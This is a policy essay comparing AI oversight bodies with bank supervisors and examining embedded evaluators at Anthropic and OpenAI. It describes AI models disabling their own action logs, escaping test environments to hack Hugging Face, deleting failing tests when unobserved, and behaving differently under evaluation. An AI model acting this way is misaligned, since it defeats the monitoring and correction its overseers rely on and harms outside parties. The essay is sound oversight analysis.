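Large banks and nuclear plants deal with officials who know their sites and staff. Frontier AI developers deal with a handful of public bodies, most of them new, and none appears to give each company its own team, as the New York Fed does with large banks. Four are worth comparing with bank supervisors: the UK's AI Security Institute, the European Commission's AI Office, California's Office of Emergency Services, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. President Trump has also laid out a self-regulatory safety framework, which companies were starting to adopt in October 2026, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

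None of the four can enforce a duty as broad as Principle 11. A hypothetical developer, Carrow, illustrates what would happen if they could. Carrow plans to release a new model in three weeks. In internal tests, the model has twice switched off the program that records its actions, finished its task and switched the program back on. Nobody has been harmed. Most of the engineers blame a badly written test, but two think the model was avoiding its monitors. A bank with an unconfirmed problem of similar importance would have to tell the PRA, as the Standard Chartered case shows.

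### The UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in November 2023, under a slightly different name, to research the risks of advanced AI. It tests frontier models with the developers' agreement, often before release. In 2024, it and its US counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. In 2025, the department signed non-binding memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI.

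At AISI, a developer usually deals with researchers who study its models. The two sides probably talk most in the weeks before a launch. Unlike bank supervisors, the researchers focus mainly on what the models can do and how well their safeguards hold up, not on the company's managers or finances.

AISI's great strength is its staff. In July 2025 the independent experts who had led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for AI companies, cited AISI as an example of how a government should recruit. Its own head-hunting team made trips to California. It paid technical staff much more than government usually does, hired them quickly, and had attracted people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Someone who has helped build a frontier model would understand Carrow's problem at once.

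But the same experts pointed out that AISI has no regulation to enforce. It sees what a company agrees to show it, and outside evaluators who depend on such agreement often see little. Uuk (2026) cites the experience of METR, a private evaluator, in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results, and its tests could not reliably detect a model that was deliberately underperforming. Government researchers may get more access than METR did, but they also need the company's agreement.

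In July 2024 the UK government said it would seek legislation covering the developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

AISI performs the channel function best of the four. It can also set expectations informally, because developers soon learn what AISI's researchers care about, and its tests may find something a developer has missed or withheld. It can't reward candour with lighter oversight, because it doesn't oversee anyone. But it offers expert testing that developers might otherwise have to pay for, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it.

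If Parliament added an open-ended duty tomorrow and made AISI the recipient, a developer that was honest but unsure would have somebody well qualified to ask. Carrow's engineers might mention the missing records to the researchers who were testing the model. But the developer could now be penalised for staying silent, or for answering late or incompletely. Carrow's lawyers would probably want to approve anything its engineers told AISI, and the informal conversations that make the institute useful could stop. Banks face a similar problem, because what they tell a supervisor can later appear in a penalty notice. However, banks must accept supervision, while a developer can currently stop cooperating with AISI. Parliament could reduce the problem by giving enforcement to another body, though developers would still worry about what AISI passed on.

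### The European Commission's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the powers that AISI lacks. The EU's AI Act puts extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, require access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

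In March 2026 the Commission published draft rules on how it would evaluate models. Uuk welcomed several of the powers in them. Evaluators could examine a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computers it runs on. They could have any access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission could also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were testing, and order interim measures such as keeping a model off the market. As drafted, these powers are close to a bank examiner's. An evaluator with employee-level access might find the gaps in Carrow's records without Carrow's help.

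However, an evaluation is a single exercise, and the draft left its length to the Commission's discretion. Uuk wanted longer evaluations for riskier models. In this respect the AI Office's powers look more like the FCA's thematic reviews of small firms than like a resident team, because a company that has just been evaluated may not expect another evaluation soon.

#### What providers send, and what comes back

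Most regular contact happens under the Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to comply with the Act. Signatories send the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework, and of each update, within five business days of confirming it. Before releasing a model, they send a report on its risks. They also report serious incidents within deadlines that depend on severity, such as two days for an incident that affects critical infrastructure.

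The frameworks would be very useful to a supervisor. Each one defines tiers of risk, explains what the provider will do on reaching each tier, and estimates when the provider will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. An official who read that Carrow expected to reach the next tier in the spring could write back in January to ask for an update and to say that the office wanted to hear about any interference with monitoring. Such a letter would serve the same purpose as the PRA's instruction to Standard Chartered on dollar liquidity. But the Code commits only the companies, so the AI Office can choose whether to write back.

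The EU also comes closest of the four to having an open-ended duty. The Act requires providers to cooperate with the Commission, which resembles the first half of Principle 11. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission adds that the AI Office expects providers of the riskiest models to report proactively, and it encourages informal cooperation during training. Guidelines can't create a new legal duty, so a provider that kept quiet about a doubtful matter would probably not have broken the law. Carrow might have to mention the missing records in its report on the model, which covers how the model behaves, but it could reasonably describe them as a fault in a test.

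The Act and the Code reward candour to some extent. The Commission takes a provider's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, and under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Other people may reveal what a provider fails to report. Businesses that build products on a provider's model can complain to the Commission about the provider. Uuk wanted the Commission to protect the identity of businesses that complain, because a provider could retaliate by raising their prices or cutting off their access. The experts who led the drafting of the Code also asked for a whistleblower channel, and the AI Office opened one in November 2025.

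#### How many people it would take

The same experts backed a call to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They had drafted the chapter assuming that its obligations would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, so a unit of 100 would have 7 to 20 people per provider. In 2014, the New York Fed had about 20 people, including specialists, for each of its largest banks. Some of the 100 would have other work, such as writing guidance, but the comparison suggests that bank-style supervision of frontier developers would need dozens of skilled officials rather than thousands.

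That depends on the number of providers staying small. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the experts warned that hundreds of models could pass that mark within a few years. Unless the Commission narrowed the category, the unit would have to divide its attention among many companies far from the frontier.

They also thought highly of the AI Office's staff but found them always working to urgent deadlines. Nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier and considering what they meant for the office. Officials who don't know what is coming can hardly tell a company what to watch for. The office is also far from the developers in San Francisco, which is nine hours behind Brussels, and Shin's results suggest that remoteness weakens supervision.

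Public bodies also have to find qualified officials. The draft rules on evaluations judged an outside expert's independence by their ties over the previous 12 months. Uuk proposed ignoring past ties to AI companies until August 2028, because so few people outside the companies are qualified, and then tightening the test. Experts would have to wait 12 months after their appointment before taking a job with a provider, much like senior US bank examiners. This seems a sensible compromise, because a rule strict enough to rule out capture would currently exclude most of the people who could understand the models.

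If the EU added an open-ended duty now, it could punish a provider that ignored it and would have some chance of detecting the breach. But nobody would have the job of telling each provider what the AI Office wanted to know. A stretched office would probably start with published examples, as the FCA has for small firms. The FCA relies on guidance because it has far too many firms to write to each one, so this would be an odd way to treat a dozen or so companies that the EU considers a systemic risk.

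### California's Office of Emergency Services

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) coordinates the state's response to wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters. Since January 2026 it has also received reports from frontier developers under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text of the law on the legal database Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

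Large developers also send summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law requires these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Officials could learn about a model from them months before its release.

Developers normally deal with Cal OES through a secure online portal, linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The law requires Cal OES to review incident reports but doesn't provide for meetings or authorise it to inspect a company or question its staff. A developer that learns more after reporting an incident "may" file an amended report. The Attorney General enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

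People disagree about how much checking this amounts to. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their risks while empowering government bodies to verify what they say. But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

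The first year mostly supports ARI's view. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that an outside watchdog, the Midas Project, alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by failing to publish risk assessments it had promised. When the Attorney General wanted more detail about OpenAI's security, he had to serve a subpoena, which a supervisor would not have needed. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They regard the law as a first step that will generate evidence for later policy.

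#### A hack that was not on the list

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. None of these incidents triggered SB 53, California's AI safety law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the OpenAI case did not reach the reporting threshold. Nobody at Hugging Face was hurt, and the law's triggers mostly involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale.

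This is a clear example of a closed list missing something important. A duty worded like Principle 11 would have covered the hack. Any sensible regulator would want to know that a company's models had broken into another company, and OpenAI would not have needed a named supervisor to tell it that. California would gain something from an open-ended duty in cases this obvious, even if its officials never met a developer.

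OpenAI disclosed the hack although it had no duty to do so and no supervisor. This is only weak evidence of its candour, because Hugging Face could have gone public at any time.

Earlier events matter more for the role of supervisors. Constantin reports that the breakout by OpenAI's agents had been under way for months before they reached Hugging Face. If anyone at the company noticed something odd during those months, then like Carrow's engineers, they had a puzzling observation and no victim. An official who had already asked to hear about escapes from testing would have helped them much more than the wording of a duty alone.

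OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to watch for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Like the FCA with operational incidents, OpenAI wanted to improve a listed trigger. Its wording would cover another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, but not Carrow's, because Carrow's model has interfered only with Carrow's own systems.

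#### What an open-ended duty would meet in California

The portal is poorly suited to reporting vague concerns. By law, the reporting form must ask why an incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, but Carrow doesn't know whether it has had one. If the duty covered anything Cal OES would reasonably expect to know, the state would have to redesign the form or, better, give companies someone to call.

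Cal OES would also need people who could tell which reports mattered. Singer and colleagues include how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. Members of the public can also use the portal, so Cal OES faces a small version of the problem the FCA had with warnings about London Capital & Finance. It has at least hired some expertise, since Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works there.

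The law also lets Cal OES designate a federal reporting standard as equivalent to its own, and a developer that follows that standard then counts as complying with California's rules. The federal standard doesn't have to involve telling California anything, so the state could lose much of its information about incidents while its own law stays in force.

California may strengthen its powers over AI developers. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) says Newsom wanted advice on wider incident reporting, mandatory independent verification and auditors embedded in the companies. The recommendations, published in November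 in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state set minimum standards, expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use. They would also let officials order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its successors.

Independent testers would make it riskier for a company to withhold information, much as the PRA's "skilled person" reports do, but they would not necessarily tell the company what the state wants to know. None of the headline proposals would give a developer a regular contact in government, although a developer would presumably respond to an official who can shut a model down. That power could also discourage disclosure, since Carrow might be slower to mention its missing records to someone who could stop its launch. The legislature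 would have to pass most of these proposals, and Moses notes that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January.

### New York's office inside a bank supervisor

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) will administer the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. DFS supervises banks and insurers, and has experience of placing people inside a company. Its 2012 settlement with Standard Chartered over transactions linked to Iran required the bank to pay $340 million, accept an outside monitor for at least two years, and have DFS examiners on its premises.

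The new office is at a much earlier stage. Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). In November it opened a portal where frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must register by the start of January.

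Each of these companies must give DFS its contact details before it develops or deploys a frontier model in the state. They will also share the department's costs of running the disclosure scheme, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. UK banks likewise pay for their supervision through fees. The levy should make it easier for the office to grow, because hiring more staff need not take money from schools or hospitals.

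The office can make rules to implement the Act, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It could therefore publish examples of what it wants to know, much as the FCA does, without new legislation. It shares enforcement with the state's Attorney General, who set up her own AI unit in November. The law firm Davis Polk adds that the office can accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of New York's, so, like Cal OES, it risks being told less.

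New York's basic duty is also a list, but developers have 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days. Carrow's problem comes close to one of the items. According to IRMI's page *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a developer must report a model that uses deception to get round its controls or monitoring if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it. If Carrow's engineers can't agree on whether the model was deceiving anyone, they are unlikely to agree on whether it showed such a risk.

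If New York added an open-ended duty tomorrow, Carrow would be reporting to an office with very few staff and could expect little guidance. That might change considerably in two or three years. The office reports to the superintendent of DFS, which has examiners, procedures for handling confidential information and long experience with regulated companies. Supervision would be easier to build there than at an emergency agency. DFS could lend the office experienced examiners, though they wouldn't know much about AI. Another advantage, described in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026), is that states could use an existing financial-regulatory platform to exchange confidential AI safety reports.

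Both states' laws face federal opposition. The law firm Jones Walker noted that Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, days after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state regulation of AI. According to Moses, a Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws among others. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the main threats are a court ruling or an act of Congress. New York was still preparing to enforce its law in November 2026. But a company that expects the law to be struck down or overridden has less reason to build a good relationship with the office that administers it.

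### What silence would cost

In the earlier model, a firm discloses when the expected cost of silence, q × p × F, exceeds the cost of telling, c. New York can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A $1 million fine is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest large developer, which has annual revenue of $500 million.

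Suppose Carrow has revenue of $10 billion a year. It thinks that telling a regulator about the missing records has a 10% chance of delaying the launch by a week, which would cost $50 million, so the expected cost of telling (c) is $5 million. Suppose also that the chance that the matter is notifiable (q) is 0.1, that the chance of discovery (p) is 0.3, and that each authority enforces an open-ended duty to inform it, backed by its present fines. The table shows the expected cost of silence.

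| | Fine | Expected cost of silence | What Carrow does |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, maximum fine | $300 million | $9 million | Tells |
| EU, a third of the maximum | $100 million | $3 million | Keeps quiet |
| EU, a third of the maximum, after a letter raises q to 0.8 | $100 million | $24 million | Tells |
| New York, maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $0.03 million | Keeps quiet |
| New York, same fine, with q and p both at 1 | $1 million | $1 million | Keeps quiet |

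The Commission is unlikely to impose its maximum fine in such a doubtful case, so the second and third rows are the realistic ones for the EU. In those rows, a letter from an official changes Carrow's decision, as it did for the invented banks. A letter makes no difference in New York, because paying the fine would be cheaper than risking the delay even if the office had told Carrow exactly what it wanted and was certain to find out. California's penalties lead to the same result.

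This is nearly the reverse of UK banking, where fines are large enough that supervisors and deterrence can substitute for each other. A state that copied Principle 11, and even hired a supervisor for every developer, would waste much of the effort unless it also raised the penalties or found another source of pressure. A New York bank has a great deal to lose by annoying DFS because it needs DFS's permission to do business, whereas a developer only has to register.

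A company that hides a serious problem may face far more than the $1 million fine in the state laws once the problem hurts somebody. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had misled the public about how unsafe its products were and that its poor security had made the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". But the threat of such a lawsuit depends on visible harm, and Carrow's missing records have harmed nobody.

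## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

None of those four public bodies appears to keep staff inside a frontier developer. A private organisation has had embedded evaluators at Anthropic since October 2026. These are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with continuing access to its systems and staff. In November, OpenAI agreed to a more limited arrangement with four outside groups. Embedded evaluators are the closest thing in AI to the resident examiners at US banks, but the companies invited them in, and neither company appears to owe them a duty to inform like Principle 11.

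### From an essay to two programmes

The idea gained momentum in September 2026 with an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

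The first step of Amodei's plan was for each frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei cited the supervisors who work alongside bank employees as a precedent. He committed Anthropic to this step whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require it of them.

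On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical commentary on what followed. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is weaker than either chief executive's promise, since a company could keep it by hiring an auditor for a week.

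On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from the non-profit METR. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four groups, including METR. It presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz points out that it did not mention Altman's pledge.

### The case for going inside

One of OpenAI's four groups, Apollo Research, studies whether AI models work against their developers. It argues that outsiders need to be inside a company to test its models meaningfully, because they can learn too little from a finished model about how it came to behave as it does. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to investigate whether training rewards a model for subverting the controls on itself or its successors, whether tests can provoke such subversion, whether it happens when OpenAI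 uses models internally, and whether anyone could spot it in a model's reasoning. Someone with only the finished model could attempt the tests but would struggle to answer the other three questions.

Suppose a company trains a model to write software and rewards it whenever the software passes its tests. Early in training, the model starts deleting tests that its software would otherwise fail. The company penalises this whenever it notices, and the model learns to do it only when nobody seems to be checking. An outsider who tests the finished model may find nothing wrong. An evaluator with the training records could see the deletions and look for the same behaviour in later versions.

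Apollo found evidence for this worry in its earlier work with OpenAI. It found that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated, and that as reinforcement learning (training by reward) progresses, they can increasingly favour satisfying their grader over doing what users ask. Researchers need versions of a model from several stages of training to see that trend, and companies do not normally release these.

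The Hugging Face attack also supports Apollo's case. OpenAI was still testing the models involved, so an evaluator who waited for the finished product would have arrived too late. But this supports better access regardless of who gets it. European Commission officials could do much the same work with the powers in the Commission's draft rules.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

Six METR researchers work at Anthropic. The fullest account of their terms is a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). The researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

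METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October under an older agreement. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it redacted none of it. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report.

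Six people is a small team for a company of Anthropic's size, and far fewer than the 20 or so that the New York Fed has for each of its largest banks. But Anthropic also has evaluators other than METR. It is working with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's narrower pilots

Apollo also has a team of six, but it will stay at OpenAI for only four months. OpenAI will give it selected models, versions from different points in training, training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from them, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

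A stricter rule applies to what OpenAI's staff tell Apollo. Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has a shorter and narrower assignment at OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, to examine whether OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts from training and testing. But Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, and it describes its access as "not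 comparable" to an employee's. The two organizations intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader access, but they have not yet settled the terms.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI will examine misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can choose what to look for within that run, and has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers make training safer, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz likens Goodfire's role to contract work, which seems fair.

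| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Anthropic's models, incidents and safety practices | Whether models subvert controls | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
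| What the company can keep out of print | Set categories, under the October terms | Confidential information, and unconfirmed remarks by staff | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. None of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily. But he concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment, and hoped it would lead to something closer.

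OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Both statements may be true. A pilot is a sensible way to begin, and access to unreleased models and training records is more than most outside evaluators have had, though still much less than Altman offered in September.

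### Who pays and who can end it

Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it. When it announced this arrangement, Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for its research. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and temporary workspace.

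UK banks pay for their own supervision, so payment by itself does not make these evaluators less independent than bank supervisors. But a bank can't choose its supervisor, withhold the fee or end the relationship, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and could decline to renew their access. Two of OpenAI's pilots have fixed lengths, so OpenAI could let them expire instead of removing the evaluators. Anthropic called its access ongoing, so ending it would be more noticeable but still possible.

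Transluce has some protection while its pilot lasts. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. Transluce can therefore report to a body that OpenAI's managers don't control, though the committee is part of OpenAI's governance.

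### Whether the companies must volunteer anything

Neither company appears to have promised to tell its evaluators whatever they would reasonably expect to know. Anthropic comes closer, because it encourages employees to share information without being asked. But an employee who says nothing breaks no obligation, and Anthropic can presumably withdraw the encouragement at any time.

OpenAI mostly provides an agreed set of materials and considers requests for more. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Publishing this puts some pressure on OpenAI to agree to requests, but it does not help with things Transluce has never heard of, which are what an open-ended duty is supposed to cover.

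The difference would matter to Carrow, the invented developer whose model twice switched off the program recording its actions. On Anthropic's terms, an engineer could mention the gaps to an evaluator over lunch, and the evaluator could check the records. On Apollo's terms, an engineer the company had not approved in advance could still approach the evaluator, but the evaluator would have to involve the company before they discussed anything substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. An engineer with a vague worry may not want to start that process.

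Even if an evaluator on Apollo's terms heard about the gaps, it could not publish the engineer's account until Carrow confirmed it or the evaluator found the gaps independently. An evaluator on Transluce's terms could publish nothing about the model while Carrow used it only internally, though the board committee would see the findings. METR could pursue the problem at OpenAI if it arose in the training run under study, but perhaps not if it arose elsewhere.

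OpenAI's rules have a reasonable purpose, since engineers get things wrong and publishing a casual remark could mislead readers or help a competitor. The PRA also lets a bank respond before it publishes a penalty. But before then, the PRA can hear a casual remark from someone at the bank and investigate it, whether or not the bank has approved that person.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had already had a dispute over what its staff could tell outside evaluators. On 1 October 2026, news organisations reported that it had dismissed three safety researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). OpenAI said they had violated its protocols, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts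 ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On 9 October, OpenAI added that an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust".

The three safety researchers OpenAI fired accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that they considered working with outside safety groups part of their jobs. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. After OpenAI announced its pilots in November, he wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors really got employee-level access, and that the company was quietly retreating from Altman's promise.

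Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what their roles allowed. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and someone whose job is to help evaluators may still give them too much. But whoever is right, the dismissals probably discourage informal disclosure. Other employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over what they told outsiders, and their safest response is to tell evaluators only what a manager has cleared.

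The approved list and the rules on confirming what staff say could partly fix this. An employee on the list should no longer have to guess whether a conversation is allowed, but employees who are not on it are worse off. The staff who first knew about Standard Chartered's dollar error were well below senior management, and such a list could easily leave out people like them.

An AI company decides what its employees may tell a private evaluator, and can treat a mistaken disclosure as a breach of contract. A bank employee who answers a regulator's question is in a stronger position, because the bank itself must be open with its regulators.

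### What METR has found

METR publicly criticised Anthropic before getting employee-like access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report in which Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research as very low. METR agreed with that conclusion but not with how Anthropic had reached it. Much of the evidence came from a survey of how staff used the model, which METR thought was too small and too badly framed to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR relied mainly on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

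On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on deeper access. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public risk report with the private version. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two, which would mean doing a year's research in six months. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less confident. The private report's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one leading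 indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was close to the private central estimate and defensible word for word, but it gave the public a firmer impression than Anthropic's own analysis supported. Nobody without access to the private report could have known this. It is the clearest example so far of embedded evaluators revealing something a company had left out.

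The same work shows how much a company can still keep from the public. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, a considerably broader right than the set categories of redaction it had announced three weeks earlier. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing.

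Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight. If it has found ways to make AI research much faster, publishing them could speed up the race that Amodei wants to slow. But METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Outside scientists therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points where a second opinion would be most useful.

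OpenAI's pilots do not appear to have produced any published findings yet. Transluce was due to start only in early December.

### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Writing in mid-September, before Anthropic had published any terms, Gyges objected first to METR's personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client would have to stand aside.

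Gyges also questions METR's finances. METR accepts free model use that could be worth millions of dollars. Some of its funding comes from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI non-profits, had paid for. Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there. Gyges acknowledges that METR has mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient, and cannot prove that anyone intended the RAND money for METR.

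Two further objections concern METR's capacity and power. METR has told the press that it employs about 35 people, while Anthropic employs thousands. Anthropic can also remove METR if METR becomes troublesome, whereas a bank cannot opt out of supervision.

The October terms partly address these concerns. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication, and says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, yet got much better access in October and in November published findings that were probably unwelcome to Anthropic. This is some evidence that criticism does not lead to expulsion, though Anthropic has so far had good reason to want a tough evaluator, because having one gives it credibility. A finding that threatened an important launch would be a stronger test.

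The personal ties are harder to remove, because few people outside the companies understand frontier models well. Uuk proposed relaxing the EU's rules on past ties for the same reason. OpenAI has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A cooling-off period can discourage evaluators from going easy on a future employer, but it does nothing about friendships.

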